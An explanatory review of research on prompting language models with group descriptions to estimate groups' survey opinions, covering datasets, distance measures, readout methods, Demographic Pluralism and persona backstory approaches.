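# Generating Group-Specific Perspectives from Natural-Language Descriptions, and How Far This Extends to Unseen Groups

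## What does it mean to condition a model on a group description?

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. That earlier text can describe who is answering, so researchers have begun to use language models to estimate what groups of people think. They write a group description into the prompt (anything from "a Democrat" to a life story), add a question, and record what the model produces. Survey researchers hope this will give them cheap first estimates of what hard-to-reach people think. Developers of AI systems are interested because they want a system's behaviour to reflect more than one set of preferences.

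The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans whether they worry a lot, a little or not at all about paying their bills. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports that the shares were 34, 40 and 26 percent across the whole population, and 12, 43 and 45 percent among people earning $100,000 or more. A researcher can ask a model the same question twice, first with a prompt that asks for the average American and then with one that asks for Americans in the top income bracket. If the method works, each set of model answers should be close to the matching human shares.

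Conditioning a model on a group means giving it a description of that group, so that it produces p(answer | question, description), the probability of each answer given both the question and the description. When the description appears only in the prompt, the model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) do not change, and the method is called persona prompting.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where M stands for the model, H for humans, x for the question, y for the answer and g for the group. In P_H, g is a group of people, but in P_M it is a string of words describing them. "Americans earning $100,000 or more" and "well-off Americans" may refer to much the same people, whose worries about bills do not depend on which description is used. The model, however, receives a different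 input for each description and may well return different outputs.

### Three kinds of output

Researchers ask for three different things from a conditioned model, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

A perspective is a short text that gives a view a member of the group might hold on one question, and the reasons for it. A high earner's might be, "We have half a year of savings, so the bills don't keep me up." The text doesn't show how many members of the group hold that view. Some people in the same bracket carry a large mortgage, and 12 percent of the bracket worries a lot.

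An answer distribution is the share of the group that chooses each option, such as (0.12, 0.43, 0.45). Getting one from perspectives takes a further step. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generate several perspectives for each group, obtain a distribution from each, and average these distributions with equal weights, since nobody has counted how many real members hold each view. A correct distribution doesn't show that the perspectives behind it are accurate because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can match how often people choose an answer without recovering why they choose it.

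The third output is which of two model responses the group would prefer. Many training methods need data in this form. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way to build it from surveys. A reply that gives the group's most common answer is labelled "chosen", and a reply that gives any other answer is labelled "rejected". On the bills question, 45 percent of high earners answer "not at all" and 43 percent answer "a little", yet every pair built this way would present "not at all" as what high earners prefer. A model that gave "not at all" a probability of 0.95 would rank all of these pairs correctly, but its answer distribution would be badly wrong. The procedure also leaves out questions on which all the compared groups have the same most common answer, because they don't help distinguish the groups. This is sensible for training, but it means the model gets no training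 on cases where the groups agree.

### Why anyone wants this

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that this method assumes an "average" human preference worth fitting and treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60 percent of raters prefer a blunt reply and 40 percent prefer a gentle one, training on a single score for everybody favours the blunt reply, even for the 40 percent.

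Some early measurements fit the complaint. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the poll answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 US demographic groups. Each group resembled the US population as a whole more closely than any of the models did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, while real respondents' answers were spread across several. These models are now old, and the finding matters here mainly because it motivated later work.

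Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can respect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully reflect a perspective that someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population does. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a city that is considering more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would lay out the defensible positions, such as allowing exemptions or keeping current access. A steerably pluralistic model would reason from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. A distributionally pluralistic model would reproduce the population's split among the positions, perhaps 50, 30 and 20 percent.

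Each of these approaches has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a model that lists them all can create false balance. Steering by broad attributes risks ignoring differences among the people who share them. A model that matches a population will express a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it, and it is not obvious which population a general-purpose assistant should match.

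The 2024 scheme specifies what a model should do with disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani add the question of whose judgments define success. These may be the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over 65, and success at one level does not guarantee success at another. In their example, two groups of equal size choose between two options, and 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages gets the overall 50-50 split exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

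Conditioning a model on a group description is primarily a form of steerable pluralism, with a country or a subgroup as the reference. When the evidence is a set of survey shares, it is also a distributional claim. Most work has focused on these two kinds of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by goal and reference, and of their 38 assignments, 16 were to steerable pluralism, 18 to distributional pluralism and 4 to Overton pluralism.

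### Fixed labels and free text

Information about a group can go in two places, one of which is the model's parameters. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each group. Modular Pluralism (2024) fine-tunes a separate language model for each of several broad communities on texts from that community. Such systems work from a fixed list of groups. Each group needs its own data, and a group that is not on the list has no adapter or model. Wu and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared their method with one that learns a set of weights for each country. Their full test questions covered 131 countries, but the comparison could cover only 19.

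The other place to put a group description is the prompt, where free text isn't limited to a fixed list of groups. "Retired fishermen in northern Norway" is as easy to type as "Norwegians". The advantage grows quickly when descriptions combine attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos got 31 single-attribute groups from seven demographic dimensions, such as age, party and religion, but 1,791 groups once they included the pairs and triples found among real respondents. Few people would collect 1,791 training sets, but a program written in an afternoon could generate 1,791 descriptions.

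The hope is that a model's training text already contains enough by and about all sorts of people for a description to elicit their views, including those of people no survey has reached. There are two reasons to doubt this.

One way to judge conditioning is by how closely the model's answers match the group's. Santurkar and colleagues steered models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to the group in the prompt, but those that had matched some groups better than others still did. The scoring was also generous, because for each question it used whichever of three phrasings of the description gave the closest match to the human answers, and choosing that phrasing requires already having those answers.

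The model may also return a stereotype. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model from the AI company Anthropic how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a 73.9 percent probability to "morally unacceptable". About 31 percent of Russians had chosen that answer, roughly the same share as in the United States.

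A model that stereotypes a group can easily seem to represent it well, because its answers change when the prompt names the group, often in the right direction. On the bills question, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly shifted its answers towards less worry for high earners, but the shift was two and a half times as large as the real difference between high earners and the population. To check for this, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the group's real answers and the model's answers without a description, then subtracting the distance that remains with the description. A positive result means that the description brought the model's answers closer to the group's. If the model overshoots so far that its answers end up further from the group's than they were without the description, the result is negative.

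### What counts as the right answer

Any such check needs human answers, and two datasets supply them for much of the literature.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to privacy, with answers broken down for 60 US demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from two cross-national sources, with 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project on values and beliefs around the world. That makes 2,556 questions, broken down by country. (Some later papers, Wu and colleagues among them, use a processed version with 2,088.)

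In both datasets, the right answer to a question is the share of a group that chose each option, rather than a single correct option. OpinionQA calculates these shares using Pew's weights, which correct for people whom the panel over- or under-represents, and leaves refusals out of the comparison. GlobalOpinionQA divides the number of respondents in a country who chose an option by the number who answered. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41.2 percent of its respondents in the United States chose "A strong economy", compared with 48.67 percent in Turkey and 83.08 percent in Russia. The Anthropic model, with no country in the prompt, gave that option 1.35 percent.

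Because both datasets come from polls, they record only what people chose from a short list in a particular year. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national percentages hide differences of opinion within a country. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether agreement on multiple-choice questions predicts anything about a model's behaviour in ordinary conversation.

Results on these datasets also depend on the type of model and how much help the prompt gives it. A base model has only learned to continue text, mostly from the internet. A post-trained model has been trained further, often with human feedback, to act as an assistant. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the description and the question. In a few-shot test, it also contains worked examples, which may only show the answer format or may reveal a lot about the group. For example, the few-shot prompt in *Speak vs. Know*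 (2026) lists the group's answers to related questions before the new question. Doing well with that prompt shows that a model can extrapolate from a group's known opinions, which is a useful skill but a different one from inferring opinions from a description.

### Three ways to measure a miss

Suppose a model asked about high earners returned the answer distribution of the whole population. It would give (0.34, 0.40, 0.26), but the correct distribution for high earners is (0.12, 0.43, 0.45).

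Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.22. It is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. It ignores the order of the options, so a move from "a lot" to "a little" counts as much as a move from "a lot" to "not at all".

Wasserstein distance, which some papers call earth mover's distance, measures how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring options are one step apart, then 0.03 of the respondents move one step, from "a lot" to "a little", and 0.19 move two steps, from "a lot" to "not at all". The distance is 0.03 + 0.38 = 0.41. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because most poll answers form a scale. They divide the distance by its largest possible value (here 2) and subtract the result from 1, which gives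 the example a score of about 0.80. Averaged over OpinionQA, with no description in the prompt, the base model davinci scored 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708, so it was further from both groups and, unlike davinci, closer to the higher earners. Wasserstein distance treats the step from "a lot" to "a little" as equal to the step from "a little" to "not at all", which may not be true, and it is meaningless for options with no natural order, such as a list of political parties.

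Jensen-Shannon distance, which comes from information theory, compares each distribution with the average of the two, here (0.23, 0.415, 0.355). The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution from that average is the sum, over the options, of each option's share times the logarithm of the ratio between its share and the average share. The mean of the two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, about 0.059 with base-2 logarithms, and its square root is the distance, about 0.24. Natural logarithms would give a distance of 0.20, so papers need to specify the base. The distance ignores the order of the options, as total variation does, but unlike total variation it heavily penalises a model for giving no probability to an answer that some people choose.

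The next table compares three wrong predictions for an imaginary group whose true answers are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first is an example from Wu and Bodhwani.

| Prediction | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.0): drops the rarest answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1): shifts a tenth by one step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2): shifts a tenth by two steps | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

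These mistakes all get the same score under total variation. The worst by far is the first under Jensen-Shannon distance and the third under Wasserstein distance. Whether one method beats another may therefore depend on the measure, so it is safest to report more than one. Wu and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon distance throughout, repeat the comparison with earth mover's distance for questions with ordered options, and reach the same conclusions.

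All three measures treat the human shares as exact, but the shares are subject to sampling error. Rennard and Xypolopoulos accept groups with as few as 20 respondents, and in a group of 20 one person's answer changes a share by five percentage points. To estimate how much of a distance is due to sampling noise, they randomly split each real group of at least 40 respondents into two halves and measured the total variation between the halves. This sampling-noise floor averaged 0.079 for groups with one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The floor is an overestimate because each half is smaller, and so noisier, than the full group, but we can still learn little about the model from an error close to it.

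Running the model more often does not lower the floor. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* explains that repeated queries make the estimate of the model's output more precise, but a more precise estimate of what the group thinks requires more respondents.

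## How does a model turn a description into perspectives and an answer distribution?

The simplest group description is one line before the survey question, and it can take several forms. In the question-and-answer form, a researcher who wants a Democrat's view writes a short interview transcript in which the interviewer asks about politics, the participant replies "I am a Democrat", and the interviewer then asks the survey question. The first-person form omits the interviewer and opens with a self-description in the participant's voice. The "answer as if" form gives an instruction, such as "Answer the following question as if you were a Democrat."

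An interview transcript suits a base model because a likely continuation is another reply from the same participant. Researchers usually give post-trained models an instruction instead. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave base models an interview transcript to continue and told post-trained models to write the response of "a person with the following attribute". In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used the line "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." That line alone doesn't specify whether the model should give one member's answer or the group's usual answer. Answers should vary from run to run in the first case, because members differ, but not in the second.

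### Reading out a distribution

Whatever form the prompt takes, there are three common ways to estimate from the model's output what share of the group would choose each option.

The method that needs the least computation gets the answer distribution from the probabilities inside the model. The prompt lists the options under letters. At the point where the answer would come, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. The researcher takes the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the whole distribution in a single run. However, a letter's probability depends partly on its place in the list, regardless of which option it labels, and the providers of some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities.

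In repeated sampling, the researcher runs the same prompt, say, a hundred times, treats each run as one person, and counts the answers. A variant that uses less compute asks for thirty answers in a single response, as a string of letters.

The remaining option is to ask for the percentages outright, so that the model writes "A: 25%, B: 20%" and so on.

Meister and colleagues compared the three methods on a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for the heads and tails tokens were far from the stated figure. The model came much closer when it generated a string of thirty flips or stated the odds directly.

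The choice of readout mattered as much for real opinions. The researchers averaged errors over US polls, cross-national polls and a new survey about which books people would like to read. GPT-4's total variation from the human shares was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote thirty answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read the letter probabilities. A guess that gives every option the same share scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much better or much worse than an uninformed guess depending on the readout. Temperature scaling, which flattens the letter probabilities with one adjustable number, reduced the error from 0.550 to 0.273. This suggests that much of the error came from overconfidence.

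All five models in the comparison, which date from 2023 and 2024, were most accurate when they stated the answer distribution as percentages. When they had to produce answers instead, the error rose by 44 percent for Anthropic's Opus and by 9 percent for GPT-3.5. Chance explains part of this increase, since even thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

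### Simulating individuals or asking for the shares

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one individual at a time, and many such answers make up the distribution. In estimation, the model predicts the distribution directly. They suspected that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether language models can simulate opinion partly because the studies had tested different tasks.

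The study used 59 four-option questions from a Pew survey on economic issues and tested three open base models and their post-trained versions. It ran every question without a group description and with each of six descriptions: Democrat, Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income and Protestant. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text replies per question without seeing the options, and another language model then matched the replies to options. This removes any effect of option order but introduces some matching error. The matching model agreed with a human annotator on 74 percent of a sample of 200 replies.

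The table gives the average total variation from the human answers. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Every base model was far better at emulation than its post-trained version. The post-trained version was better at estimation in two pairs, and the two versions were nearly equal in the smallest pair. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial post-trained model from Anthropic, had the lowest estimation error, 0.142, but it has no public base version to compare it with.

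Asking a strong post-trained model is therefore the better choice when a project needs only the answer shares. A base model is better when the project needs the replies themselves, as in a simulated interview, though its accuracy is still modest. The base models beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons on total variation, but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, which gives partial credit for landing on a neighbouring option.

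In emulation, the base models also understated the differences between groups, producing about 70 percent of the real difference, while the post-trained models produced about twice the real difference. The post-trained models' replies were also more repetitive. By a measure of shared two-word sequences, they were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had raised the randomness of the sampling. Grief-Albert and colleagues consider the possibility that post-training gives the model a single character, the helpful assistant, who then plays the Democrat. A simpler explanation is that post-training just makes outputs less varied, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

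Estimation gives numbers without perspectives, while emulation with a post-trained model tends to repeat much the same perspective. One remedy is to first generate a range of viewpoints, then have the model answer once for each.

### A trained model for each community

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) gets these viewpoints from six small language models, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning texts from either news or social media. Each of these community models writes a comment on the question. The main model reads one comment at a time and produces an answer distribution dᵢ for each. The final distribution is the weighted sum Σ wᵢdᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and can reflect the sizes of the communities.

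On GlobalOpinionQA, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance by 14.9 percent on average. The gain was largest for the United States (25.8 percent) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3 percent), which is unsurprising because the training texts came mainly from American and other Western sources. When Feng and colleagues extended the system with a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by 6.7 percent. But each community still contributes only one comment per question, even if its members disagree.

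### Demographic Pluralism step by step

Demographic Pluralism (Wu and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the trained communities with group descriptions that a program builds from population statistics. It needs no survey answers and no further training.

1. *Choose the attributes.* Age and gender are always included. A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity are likely to affect answers to this question in this country. For a question that asked Belgians whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, it chose education and religion.

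2. *Build and weight the groups.* The program forms every combination of the attributes' values. Public statistics usually give the share of each value by itself (a marginal), such as the share of Christians, but not the share of each combination. The program therefore multiplies the marginals: w̄ᵢ = P(A₁ = aᵢ₁) × … × P(Aₘ = aᵢₘ), where aᵢₖ is the value that group i has on attribute Aₖ.

3. *Filter and renormalise.* The program deletes combinations with zero weight. A language model then judges whether each remaining combination is likely to exist in the country's population, and the program deletes those it rejects. Dividing each surviving weight by the sum of the surviving weights makes them add up to 1 again: wᵢ = w̄ᵢ / Σ w̄.

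4. *Write a prototypical persona.* For working-age Christian men in Belgium with higher education, the generating model produced Pieter, a 35-year-old software engineer in Brussels who goes to church regularly.

5. *Write several perspectives.* The same model writes one to three views that a person with this profile might hold. In one of Pieter's, Germany is too dominant and neglects small members such as Belgium. In another, its influence is about right for a major country that works with its partners.

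6. *Get one distribution per perspective.* An opinion model, which may differ from the generating model, receives the persona and one perspective in a prompt that begins "You are a person from Belgium", followed by the survey question. The researchers read its distribution Pᵢⱼ from the probabilities of the option letters.

7. *Average within groups, then across them.* If group i has mᵢ perspectives, the group's share for option o is Dᵢ(o) = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(o). With n groups, the equal-weighted prediction for the country is P(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(o).

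Wu and colleagues try two other ways to combine the groups. Population weighting uses Σ wᵢDᵢ(o), and inverse weighting makes each group's weight proportional to 1 − wᵢ, which favours small groups.

Suppose the question is whether shops should open on Sundays and, for simplicity, the only attributes are age and religion. In an imaginary country, 80 percent of people are under 65, and 95 percent belong to the majority faith. The filter rejects older people of the minority faith as implausible.

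| Group | Product of marginals | Weight after filter | Probability of "yes" for each perspective | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, majority faith | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.768 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Under 65, minority faith | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 65 and over, majority faith | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.192 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 65 and over, minority faith | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 | deleted | none | none |

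Equal weighting predicts that (0.70 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 3 = 50 percent of the country will say yes. Population weighting predicts 62 percent because most people are in the first group. Inverse weighting predicts 44 percent. The perspectives are the same in all three cases, so the choice of weights changes the prediction by up to 18 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues give an example using a real question, which asked Pakistanis whether protecting the environment should come first even if it slows growth and costs jobs. The human shares, from "completely agree" to "completely disagree", were 0.30, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.16. When the prompt named only the country, the model gave 0.26, 0.52, 0.12 and 0.10. Demographic Pluralism generated eleven perspectives for four groups and predicted 0.28, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.17. These figures match a plain average of the eleven perspectives, whereas averaging within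 groups first would give 0.27, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.16. The example illustrates how the method is meant to work, but its prediction is much more accurate than the method's typical one.

The same example casts doubt on the letter-probability readout, because it shows that a clear perspective can still produce a distribution that contradicts it. One of the six community models from *Modular Pluralism* generated a comment that ended with the answer "completely agree". Given that comment, the opinion model assigned a probability of 0.05 to "completely agree" and 0.44 to "completely disagree".

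### How well it works

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write the personas and perspectives, and tried four open models in turn as the opinion model. They also report results for VITAL, a subset of 1,676 pairs on health and the environment.

The Jensen-Shannon distance was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than that of *Modular Pluralism*, depending on the opinion model and the question set. Both extremes come from VITAL. On the full set, the reduction ranged from 12.8 to 24.5 percent. The next table gives the distances on the full set, with any groups weighted equally. The last three rows are ablations, each of which removes one component of the method.

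| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names only the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Six community models | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Without demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| One perspective per group | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Same attributes for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

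Using only one perspective per group hurt results most on this set, with every opinion model tested. With Qwen2.5-7B, groups with one perspective each scored hardly better than naming the country (0.385 against 0.391). Using several perspectives without groups brought the score down to 0.306, and using both brought it down to 0.268. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several perspectives, and the demographic descriptions added a smaller but consistent gain.

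Using several perspectives might help because they can introduce views that a single one misses, but also because they can flatten an overconfident readout, much as temperature scaling did for GPT-4. If three distributions each put nearly all their probability on a different option, their average will be spread out whether or not the perspectives are realistic. Wu and colleagues have some evidence that the extra probability goes to the right options. On questions where no answer had more than 60 percent support, their method was also closer to the human distribution among the less popular options. But none of their baselines is a flattened version of the country prompt, which would show how much of the gain comes from realistic perspectives.

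On VITAL, by contrast, the most harmful change was using the same attributes for every question, which raised the distance from 0.255 to 0.353 with Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B was an exception to the finding that several perspectives help. On VITAL, its distance was lower with one perspective per group (0.275) than with the full method (0.328).

Richer perspectives did not help either. When Wu and colleagues replaced the generating model with the much larger Qwen3-32B and kept Qwen2.5-7B as the opinion model, the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full set and from 0.255 to 0.310 on VITAL. The larger model wrote more detailed personas and more varied perspectives, but more varied wording doesn't guarantee a better range of answers. In a published example about air pollution in Argentina, one of Mistral-7B's three perspectives described it as a very big problem, but none of Qwen3-32B's did.

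Equal weighting did slightly better overall than population weighting, even though a country's answer distribution depends on how large its groups are. The difference was never more than 0.008 on the full set. Wu and colleagues point out that groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors, so population weighting gave more influence to worse predictions. This association was weak, with rank correlations between −0.006 and 0.137. The error measure also compares each group's predicted answers with those of the whole country, so it counts a group's real difference from its country as error. The researchers warn against treating equal weighting as a universal rule.

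Running all these prompts with Mistral-7B on one graphics processor took 61,884 seconds, compared with 854 for the country prompt and 59,856 for the six community models. An average country-question pair had 32 groups and 88 perspectives. The method still beat the community models in most settings when it kept only the five perspectives with the largest population weights, so a faster version may be possible, but the researchers have not measured its running time.

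### Are the groups themselves right?

Wu and colleagues checked whether errors were merely cancelling out between groups by using individual survey responses to work out the real answers of people who matched each generated group. This was possible for 724,395 of 917,876 groups. The average distance from the real group was 0.381 with one perspective per group and 0.267 with several. At the country level, using several perspectives reduced the distance from 0.314 to 0.211.

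The improvement from using several perspectives is large, and it can't come only from errors cancelling in the national total. It is weaker evidence that the model captures how groups differ, because both versions use the same group descriptions and the comparison isolates the effect of extra perspectives. Testing the descriptions would require a group-blind baseline, which predicts the same answer distribution for every group in a country. If the country's average came just as close to each group's answers, the descriptions would be adding nothing.

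Some of the remaining 0.267 must also be sampling noise, because a national survey of 1,000 people split into 32 groups averages only about 31 respondents per group.

### Comparison with methods that use survey answers

Demographic Pluralism does not use anyone's survey answers. To find out how much this hurts its performance, Wu and colleagues divided the questions at random, gave 35 percent of them to methods that learn from real answers, and tested all the methods on another 57 percent.

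One competitor, by Cao and colleagues, fine-tunes the opinion model on real answer distributions. It did clearly better with Mistral-7B, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292, but worse with the other three models: 0.362 against 0.272 for Phi-3.5, 0.539 against 0.270 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.314 against 0.281 for Qwen3-14B. The Qwen2.5-7B result is also worse than the plain country prompt (0.394), so the training recipe probably failed for that model. The Mistral-7B result is the lowest distance in the comparison, which suggests that real answers are worth using when they are available.

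On these test questions, the lead over *Modular Pluralism* was between 4 and 14 percent, smaller than on the full set. The community models did better here (0.308 against 0.355 with Qwen2.5-7B, for example), while the scores of the country prompt and Demographic Pluralism hardly changed.

*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses survey answers to learn how much each simulated person should count. For each survey, a program generates up to 300 personas from a wide range of attributes, such as ideology and cognitive biases, and adds more of the kinds that produce varied answers, without trying to match the make-up of the population. It then finds weights wⱼ that minimise Σ (r − Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ)² plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Here r is the real share of respondents who chose an option, dⱼ is 1 if persona j chose that option and 0 if not,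 and the outer sum runs over all options of the training questions. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, and the smaller panel that remains is used to predict answers to other questions in the same survey.

Across 14 Pew surveys, the panels had a mean squared error of 0.014. When the program drew its personas from a collection based on US census data and fitted the weights in the same way, the error was 0.029. On one survey about science, a simple average of the personas had an error of 0.0332, compared with 0.0087 for fitted weights.

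A panel of personas can reproduce a population's answers without its members resembling the people in that population. Wang and colleagues took a pool they had generated for the United States, refitted its weights to some of Hong Kong's answers, and predicted the rest better on average than with a pool generated for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong pool did better more often on the questions where the two populations differed most.

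Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on the 19 countries for which they could fit such weights. Demographic Pluralism had the lower Jensen-Shannon distance with all four opinion models, by 0.069 with Mistral-7B but only 0.011 with Qwen3-14B. The test was not ideal for fitted panels, because Wang and colleagues designed theirs to predict unseen questions within one survey and GlobalOpinionQA combines many surveys. Only Demographic Pluralism can predict answers for countries without survey data, and it needs population statistics to do so.

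### Who is missing from the groups

Multiplying marginals assumes that the attributes are independent, for example that people's religion is unrelated to their age or education. This assumption is often false. If most members of a minority faith immigrated recently as young workers, the product gives too much weight to older members and too little to younger ones. The education figures add another error because they describe adults aged 25 to 64, but the program also applies them to older people.

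Equal weighting avoids these errors only by ignoring group size. In the Belgian example, 13 of the 29 groups consist of people aged 65 or over. Together they have about 24 percent of the population weight, but equal weighting gives them 45 percent of the influence on the final answer. Choosing different attributes or a stricter filter would change the 45 percent figure even if Belgium's population stayed the same.

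The filter can also remove people who exist. Over the whole experiment, it rejected nearly half of the combinations with a weight above zero. The Belgian list includes working-age Muslims with secondary education or less, but none with higher education, and no Muslims aged 65 or over. Working-age Muslims with higher education would make up about 2 percent of the population by the method's own product rule, yet the list keeps another group whose weight is 0.015 percent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude real minorities, and here it seems to have done so because of a stereotype about who goes to university.

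Finally, the program can only combine attributes from a fixed list: age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. Age has just two bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over, so a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old can belong to the same group. The list leaves out income, political party and region, so the method could not build a group of high earners for the question about worrying over bills, even though income is the most obvious thing to ask about there.

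## Can groups be described without a fixed list of categories?

A researcher can type "shift workers who care for a parent" into a prompt, but Demographic Pluralism could not produce that description because it uses five fixed attributes. Many other systems have the same limit, since they fill in a template from a short list even when the result reads like free text. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts people by eleven attributes, each with a closed set of options. The options for religion are Protestant, Roman Catholic, atheist, agnostic and "nothing in particular", with none for Muslims or Jews.

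Scoring the output also depends on a fixed list of categories. To know how a group answered a question, a researcher needs a survey that asked the question and recorded who belongs to the group. If the survey recorded age but not working hours, the researcher cannot identify its shift workers.

Researchers have tried to replace lists of labels with life stories, statements of values, records of behaviour and traits from published studies. All of these add more information to the prompt than a few labels can. It is less clear that they can describe a group that no survey has recorded and be right about it.

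### Life stories

In Anthology, the method from *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024), the story comes first and the demographics are worked out afterwards. The researchers prompted a base model with "Tell me about yourself" and generated about 10,000 first-person accounts. One narrator is in their sixties, grew up poor in the backwoods, and remembers their mother buying roses when they would rather have had bread and milk. The researchers avoided post-trained models because they gave short and evasive answers.

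A story rarely mentions every attribute that a survey records. The researchers therefore put each story in a prompt, ask the survey's demographic questions several times, and count the answers to estimate the narrator's traits. One narrator might be 70 percent likely to be a woman and 40 percent likely to be a graduate. The score for pairing respondent i with story j is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's recorded traits: w(i, j) = Πₗ P(dⱼₗ = tᵢₗ), where tᵢₗ is the respondent's trait on attribute l and dⱼₗ is the narrator's. For a female graduate, this story would score 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Greedy matching gives every respondent the highest-scoring story, even if other respondents already have it. A stricter version uses each story only once.

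The researchers then append the respondent's recorded traits to the matched story, so the prompt contains both the story and the usual labels.

Moon and colleagues tested the prompts on six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys, measuring error as the Wasserstein distance from the human answers. With the base model Llama-3-70B, greedily matched stories had errors of 0.227, 0.313 and 0.288, which were 3 to 10 percent lower than those of the better of two prompts that only listed the traits (0.238, 0.348 and 0.296). With another base model, Mixtral-8x22B, a biography that only listed the traits beat the greedily matched stories on two of the three surveys (0.359 against 0.392, and 0.237 against 0.320). Sampling noise alone would produce an error of 0.057 to 0.091, so none of these prompts came close to the accuracy of a second human sample.

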